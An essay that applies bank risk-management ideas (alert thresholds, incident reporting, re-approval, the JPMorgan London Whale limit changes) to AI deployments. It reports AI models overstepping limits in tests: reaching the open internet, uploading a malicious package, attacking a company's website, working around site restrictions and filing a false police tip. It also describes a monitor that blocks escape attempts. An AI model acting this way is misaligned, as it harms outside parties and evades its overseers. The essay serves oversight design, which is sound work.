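The bank needs a week to notice and report a rise, a week to find the cause, and two weeks to fix it and test the fix. If attempts can double in those four weeks, amber should be at 20. An amber level of 30 would give the bank less than two weeks.

If the bank took eight weeks to respond, the formula would set the amber threshold at 10, the normal level, so the amber warning would be on most of the time. The bank would then have to respond faster. The cheapest way is a switch that cuts off the assistant's access to customer records within an hour but lets it keep answering general questions.

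The amber level also affects how often chance alone triggers it. If attempts are independent and average 10 a week, the weekly count will reach 20 by chance about once every five or six years. An amber level of 15 would be reached by chance about four times a year, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously.

The doubling time is a guess, though the bank can base it on how fast fraud has spread through its website or call centre. The formula shows why a quarterly committee can't be the first to see an indicator. Attempts that double every four weeks would go from 10 a week to about 95 between two meetings.

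### One terrible conversation in a good month

The assistant holds 2 million conversations a year, or about 167,000 a month. Suppose the AI grader reads them all and staff confirm 50 harmful ones in a typical month, a rate of 0.03%. Nearly all of these are rude or wrong answers. In March the assistant also gives a woman's new address to her violent former partner. The count rises to 51, and the rate still rounds to 0.03%. If rude answers fell by five that month, the committee's chart would show an improvement.

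Reading a random sample wouldn't help much either, because staff who read 1,000 of the month's conversations would have a 0.6% chance of picking that conversation.

AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet. The search found four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and in another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without access. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, which is obvious from a list of the cases. An average would not have shown the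 incidents or this pattern.

The bank should therefore report severe incidents by description and leave them out of the monthly rate. A single severe incident can also be strong evidence against a forecast. If managers told the committee to expect one disclosed address in ten years and one is disclosed in the first month, the forecast was probably wrong, because it implied a chance of less than 1% that this would happen.

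### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about one of the cases. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the submission in their records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

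Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police. It groups the case with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on real websites, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The police, however, complained that nobody had informed them for months, Landymore reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

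Both views are reasonable. The tip did no known harm, but only because a spam filter outside Anthropic's control happened to catch it. A risk manager would call this a near miss and want to know the cause as urgently as if a detective had spent a week investigating the tip.

The 81 days are the time Anthropic took to find the submission plus the time it then took to tell the police. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, and a rule about who must be told shortens the second. An incident record should therefore have four dates: when the event happened, when someone noticed it, when it reached a person with the power to act, and when the people affected found out. Directors who see only a count of incidents can't tell that the victim of one wasn't told for 81 days.

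Routine reports would have been too slow. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of three days before the tip, and a report on catastrophic risks might not have mentioned a false tip anyway.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is much better than finding out in October, but it probably wouldn't have caught this tip, because Haiku was supposed to be on live web pages and there was no escape to detect.

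### Changes that need fresh approval

A committee approves a particular system for a particular use, so a large enough change to either means that nobody has approved what is now running. For the bank's assistant, any of these should send it back:

- The supplier replaces or retrains the underlying model.
- The bank gives the assistant new data, a new tool or permission to act, such as blocking a card.
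- The bank offers it to new people, for example in Polish or to customers under 18.
- Someone removes or loosens a safeguard, including human review.
- An assumption behind the limit turns out to be wrong, as it would if 3% of conversations were hostile and the committee had assumed 1%.
- A severe incident occurs and the bank can't explain it.

After correcting a branch's opening hours, the bank needs only to rerun the stored test conversations and log the change. Small changes add up, though, so the bank could require full approval after every ten of them or every six months, whichever comes first. If the supplier changes something and won't tell the bank what, the bank should treat the model as new.

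Urgent safety fixes shouldn't have to wait for a committee, because the delay would prolong the harm. An engineer should be able to remove one of the assistant's abilities immediately and get approval afterwards, but should need approval before restoring it.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades that had repeatedly broken its risk limits. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened from the bank's emails, internal reports and recorded calls.

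The Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, made the trades. Its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader's positions were so large that people in the market called him the London Whale. The portfolio roughly tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

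One of the bank's main risk measures was value at risk, the loss a portfolio should not exceed on 95% of days if markets behave as the model assumes. In mid-January the Chief Investment Office's value at risk exceeded the office's limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary bankwide limit of $140 million, to expire at the end of the month.

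One of the investment office's own staff had already developed a new value-at-risk model, which was awaiting approval. Dimon received an email about the breach with a forecast that the model would cut the office's figure by 44%. The bank hurriedly approved the model and began using it in the last days of January, just before the temporary limit expired. The office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had sold nothing. This ended the breach and gave them room to take more risk.

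The model required staff to copy data into spreadsheets by hand, and the bank's own task force later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. In April the bank reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the investment office without telling investors that the model had changed. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

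Other measures showed the danger more clearly. One tracked how much the portfolio would lose or gain from a tiny rise in the cost of insuring against default. It was 100% over its limit in January and more than 1,000% over by mid-April, while the office's risk managers criticised the measure and let the breach continue. Another estimated the worst loss to expect in a year. Around the end of February it came to $6.3 billion, within about 2% of the eventual loss, but the office's senior market risk officer wrote that the figures looked like "garbage".

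The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and advisory levels between January and April. The OCC, the bank's supervisor, received routine reports showing breaches and didn't follow up. According to FA Magazine, a review by the bank's own directors concluded that managers had not raised the dangers with the board's risk committee as they should have, so the committee had no chance to address them.

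JPMorgan had five kinds of risk limits, and all of them gave warnings before the worst losses. But it had no rule requiring anyone to reduce the risk when a limit was breached.

### How a limit stops working

JPMorgan raised one limit when its traders broke it, and changed how it measured the risk instead of changing what the traders did. Either change can be legitimate. If the number of people using the bank's assistant doubles, a limit of 40 blocked attempts a week is out of date, and a sensible committee would raise it or replace it with a rate per user. The models that measure risk also have faults, and someone has to be able to correct them.

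A committee can usually tell a correction from an excuse by when it was requested and who requested it. A good reason to raise a limit would also have applied a month before the breach. JPMorgan's new model was in development before January, which counts in its favour, but the people whose risk it measured had built it and wanted it approved quickly.

The bank could require managers to report the old and new measures side by side for three months after any change. JPMorgan's directors would then have seen $132 million next to $66 million and could have asked which to believe. The bank could also allow only the body that set a limit to raise it during a breach, and only after hearing what caused the breach.

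A limit that nobody breaches may also have stopped working. It may be too far above normal for anything plausible to reach, or the measure may not detect the danger. After JPMorgan changed its model, the reported value at risk looked reassuringly low while the portfolio grew. A well-run assistant should almost never turn the indicator red, so a lack of breaches doesn't prove a fault, but the bank should check that the indicator can still turn red. Once a year it could stage a breach without warning the product team and time how long the news takes to reach the chief risk officer.

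The bank should decide how to respond to a real breach before one happens. If the assistant makes 44 blocked attempts in a week, the head of digital banking removes its access to customer records that day and tells the chief risk officer. Customers can still use the version that answers general questions, which the bank has already tested in its trial. The risk committee then decides whether to restore access. If the bank left the assistant running until the committee met, the risk would continue for as long as people argued about the measure, as it did at JPMorgan.

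### Thresholds that AI developers rewrote

AI companies have changed their own rules as their models approached the limits those rules set. In the clearest example, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the model's new safeguards but objected to weakening the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had the kind of access that the new wording excluded.

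Partly because there was no amber level, Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards when it could no longer rule out needing them. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude 4 You*, argued that a company that might soon need such protection already needs it. A company that followed this advice would start meeting a standard one model earlier and would have less reason to edit the standard in the week of a launch.

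In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks and allowed the company to release only models rated "medium" or lower. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion in February 2025. When it dropped the category, the company said it would handle the risk through other means, such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, told Fortune that the change ignored how dangerous persuasion could be for children or in authoritarian states.

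No published result shows that an OpenAI model was about to be rated "high", so OpenAI may not have changed the rule to avoid a limit. But the old rule could have stopped a launch, while a ban on campaigning works only after release and only against people OpenAI catches.

The nearest parallel to JPMorgan's new model is Anthropic's July 2026 amendment to its threshold for automated AI research. The amendment changed what counts as reaching the threshold, and a month later the company reported a speedup just short of it. But the threshold was hard to apply, and Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold, whereas JPMorgan used its new figure to end a breach and keep trading.

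These companies also published their amended policies, whereas JPMorgan at first told investors nothing about its model. That difference matters, but the new wording alone doesn't show what the old wording would have required. A developer that amends a threshold within six months of a model approaching it could publish the model's result under both versions. Its directors should ask for that comparison before approving the amendment.
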